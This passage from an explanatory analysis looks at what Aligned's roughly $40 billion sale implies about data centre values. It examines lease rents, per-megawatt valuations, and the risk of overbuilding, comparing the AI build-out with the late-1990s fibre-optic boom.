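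Long leases delay this loss, and older ones may prevent it. JLL says rents have risen nearly 70% since 2020. A tenant that agreed that year to pay $100 per kilowatt, rising 3% a year, would now pay about $119, while a new tenant would pay about $170. Even if market rents fell 25%, the owner could re-let the hall for about $127. Tenants who signed recently, when rents were high, are the most likely to ask for a cut.

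### What the $40 billion needs

The building in the example was worth $25 million per megawatt at the start and $15 million in the weak market. At $25 million, Aligned would need 1.6 GW of finished and leased capacity to be worth $40 billion, not counting any value for its plans. At $15 million, it would need about 2.7 GW. Aligned's operational capacity is not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether it meets either figure.

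Actual sales vary just as widely. CBRE lists a 72 MW data centre in Virginia that a Blue Owl trust bought for $860 million, or about $12 million per megawatt. It also lists three buildings in the same area, totalling 288 MW, that should be worth $7.8 billion once finished and leased, or about $27 million per megawatt. The difference may come from the leases or from how much cooling and electrical equipment each building includes.

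A fall in rents would most reduce the value of the data centres Aligned has planned but not built. If a new data centre costs $15 million per megawatt and is worth $25 million when leased, the right to build it is worth up to $10 million per megawatt, less an allowance for delay and risk. If lower rents cut the finished building's value to $15 million per megawatt, that right is worth nothing. Aligned could then stop building and limit its losses to what it had already spent, but the Consortium would still have paid for the plans. The Consortium could therefore have overpaid even if every hall that Aligned operates stayed full.

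Competition between buyers may also have raised the price. Investors committed a record $250.7 billion to infrastructure funds in 2025, about two and a half times as much as in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Growing threat of AI disruption boosts private infrastructure fundraising* (2026). GIP's fund was among the three largest. Brent Burnett of the investment firm Hamilton Lane said a typical fund now has 25% to 30% of its money in digital infrastructure, up from 5% within the last decade, and warned investors about that concentration. Funds with this much money to invest have few companies of Aligned's size to choose from, so they may bid more than they otherwise would.

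### The fibre-optic boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States. They expected internet traffic to grow quickly, and it did, but they laid far more cable than the traffic required. Prices collapsed after 2000, much of the fibre went unused, and large owners such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

The AI boom also depends on borrowed money and on revenue that has yet to arrive, and it is larger relative to the economy. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with peaks of 1.1% for the internet and telecommunications boom and 2.2% for the railways.

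Engineers made the fibre glut worse by learning to send many more signals through each strand. Data centre owners face a similar risk. If new chips and software cut the power needed for each task faster than people find new tasks for AI, tenants will need less space.

But telecommunications companies laid much of their fibre before they had customers for it, whereas tenants have already leased about four-fifths of the data centre space under construction in the main American markets. The equipment is also in use. *While Oracle Will Rake in Big Bucks on AI* reports that Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said 97.5% of the AI chips in its cloud were busy. Spare capacity is also harder to add to a data centre, because each extra megawatt needs its own power and cooling, while a company digging a trench could lay extra strands of fibre for little more money.

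Leasing in advance moves much of the risk of weak demand from the landlord to the tenants, but the landlord bears that risk again if they can't pay. Microsoft is a far safer tenant than most telecommunications start-ups were in 2000, but some neoclouds may not be.

Arab News pointed out that fibre from the boom still carries traffic today. Aligned's land, buildings and power connections should also last for decades, while most of its tenants' chips will need replacing much sooner. But the fibre's first owners could not repay their debts while they waited for demand to catch up, and later owners bought some of the networks very cheaply. Aligned may have to refinance several billion dollars by 2031, and a slump before then could cause it the same trouble.
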